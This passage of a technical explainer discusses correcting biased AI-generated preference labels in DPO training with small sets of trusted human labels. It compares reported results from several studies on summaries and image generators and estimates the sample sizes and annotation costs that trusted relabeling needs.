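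The correction made better use of trusted labels than mixing did. According to Haiku, debiased DPO won 73.4% of comparisons with trusted labels on 10% of the summary pairs, while ordinary DPO won 72.5% with trusted labels on 30%. With trusted labels on 5% of the pairs, or about 740, the correction added 2.4 points according to Haiku but only 0.4 according to GPT-6 Luna.

Weighting by the density ratio made little difference. Summaries had a win rate of 74.6% when a classifier estimated the weights and 74.0% when every weight was 1. One reason may be that Xia and colleagues limited the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25 to prevent a few pairs from dominating. With those limits, no trusted pair could count more than about 1.6 times as much as another, however different the two sets of responses were.

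### A variant without the Bradley-Terry model

Xia and colleagues also offer DIPO, a variant that doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the trained model's answers to the reference model's. At every training step, the labeler compares new answers from both models, and DIPO subtracts the labeler's weighted average error on the trusted pairs from the resulting estimate. For a fixed model, the corrected estimate is right on average if either the labeler's probabilities or the weights are correct.

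With Haiku as the judge, DIPO raised the win rate for summaries to 69.8%, from 65.6% for the same training on uncorrected labels, but there was no improvement with GPT-6 Luna as the judge. A version called DIPO+, which adds a term based only on the trusted labels, did better with both judges, reaching 75.8% with Haiku and 72.2% with GPT-6 Luna. However, the extra term also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the trusted labels may not explain the whole gain.

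### Are trusted labels alone enough?

Xia and colleagues didn't compare their method with DPO on the trusted pairs alone, which is the obvious alternative for a developer who has them. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for image generators in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*. They used 1,250 pairs with human labels and 3,750 pairs labeled by Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can judge images. Because they chose the human-labeled pairs at random from the same pool, they didn't need to estimate a density ratio. They scored the results with PickScore, a model trained to predict people's choices.

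| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 model, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 model, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Adding the model's labels without correcting them hardly helped, and it slightly hurt the smaller generator. With the correction, 1,250 human labels worked about as well as 5,000. The differences are several times larger than the variation between repeated evaluations, although they look small. Excluding ties, human raters also preferred images from the corrected version to those from the uncorrected mix in 54.1% of comparisons overall and 57.3% for visual quality.

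The correction helped most when the labels were biased toward a particular style, such as animation over photorealism, and less when Pham and colleagues flipped labels at random. With half of the model's labels flipped, the corrected version scored 21.65, better than the 21.56 from mixing but worse than the 21.76 from human labels alone. This agrees with the theory for averages, in which labels that carry no information only add noise, even after a correction.

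### When the model is its own labeler

The correction helped least when the image generator labeled its own training pairs. The score rose from 21.79 to 21.84, a quarter of the gain with Qwen2.5-VL as the labeler. Pham and colleagues attribute this to double-dipping, or using the same trusted labels to train the labeler and to measure its errors. A labeler can memorize the answers to pairs it trained on. If it is wrong on 20% of new pairs but only 5% of the trusted ones, the correction will miss most of its errors.

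A developer who uses an implicit reward as the labeler therefore has to set aside trusted pairs that the model has never trained on. This rules out the usual approach of training on the whole trusted dataset in the first round of DPO.

Holding out pairs doesn't help if the labeler makes different mistakes on its own responses than on the training pairs. For example, Park and colleagues found a length bias mainly on the trained models' own answers, so a correction based on the training pairs would barely reflect it. The density ratio is supposed to account for this difference, but it works only if the trusted dataset contains enough responses like the model's own, which is the overlap condition.

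Each round of self-labeling makes the problem worse, because the model's responses change. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tried to keep old labels useful by periodically retraining the reward model with more weight on pairs that the current language model was more likely to write than the old one. They had both models, so they could calculate the ratio of the two probabilities exactly. But the ratios varied so much that the researchers raised each one to the power of 0.001. With that exponent, a pair that the current model is a million times as likely to write counts at most about 1.4% more.

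The method still improved summaries. In one comparison, the win rate rose from 59.6% with standard training to 71.7% after three stages. However, 7.9 of those 12.1 points appeared when Ackermann and colleagues changed only which model the drift penalty applied to and left the reward model unchanged. The result is therefore weak evidence that reweighting can replace new labels.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes collecting fresh labels after a certain number of training steps as the usual solution. For self-labeled data, the developer would send annotators a random sample of the model's own pairs in every round. All the weights are then 1, and the third term of the error bound disappears.

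### What 100 relabeled pairs can show

Suppose annotators relabel 100 randomly chosen self-labeled pairs and disagree with the model on 20. The estimated error rate is 20%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 12% and 28%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 400 pairs, and reducing it to 1 point would take 1,600. For a group of 25 pairs, such as those on technical questions, the standard error is 8 points.

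Rare errors may not appear in the trusted sample. If the labeler wrongly rewards flattery in 1% of pairs, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 contains no example. A single example wouldn't help much either, because it would look like an annotator's mistake. Yet the same error would affect about 50 pairs in a dataset of 5,000, and DPO could learn from them.

The sample is also small for training. With 5,000 self-labeled pairs and 100 relabeled ones, each relabeled pair has 50 times the weight of a self-labeled one in the corrected loss. The correction comes entirely from the 20 disputed pairs. The developer doesn't have to name the feature that links them, but the model still has to learn it from those pairs to apply the correction elsewhere. If 17 of the 20 mistakes favor the longer response, the pattern is probably clear enough for the model to learn. If the mistakes have several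 causes, the model may memorize the pairs instead.

Collecting more trusted labels doesn't remove the annotators' own biases. If they prefer longer or less hedged answers than they should, the correction will teach the model that preference, just as matching would. Their random mistakes do less harm because they tend to average out, but they still make the correction noisier.

### The cost compared with matching

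If a suitable trusted dataset already exists, matching needs no new labels, only a little computation each round. Relabeling needs people to compare pairs every round. If each comparison takes three minutes, 100 pairs would take five hours, and about 2,950 pairs, the number Xia and colleagues used for summaries, would take almost 150 hours.

A developer can calculate in advance how many trusted labels a given level of precision requires. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for this, and warns that treating predictions as trusted labels underestimates the required sample size. In the earlier example, where the labeler picked the longer response 80% of the time and the annotators 60%, a standard error of 2 points requires about 400 trusted labels with a very large set of predictions and 600 without the predictions.

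A small sample may be more useful for choosing a length penalty than for correcting the whole loss. A penalty is a single number, so 100 labels on the model's own pairs can give a rough estimate of it. However, the penalty would again correct only length.
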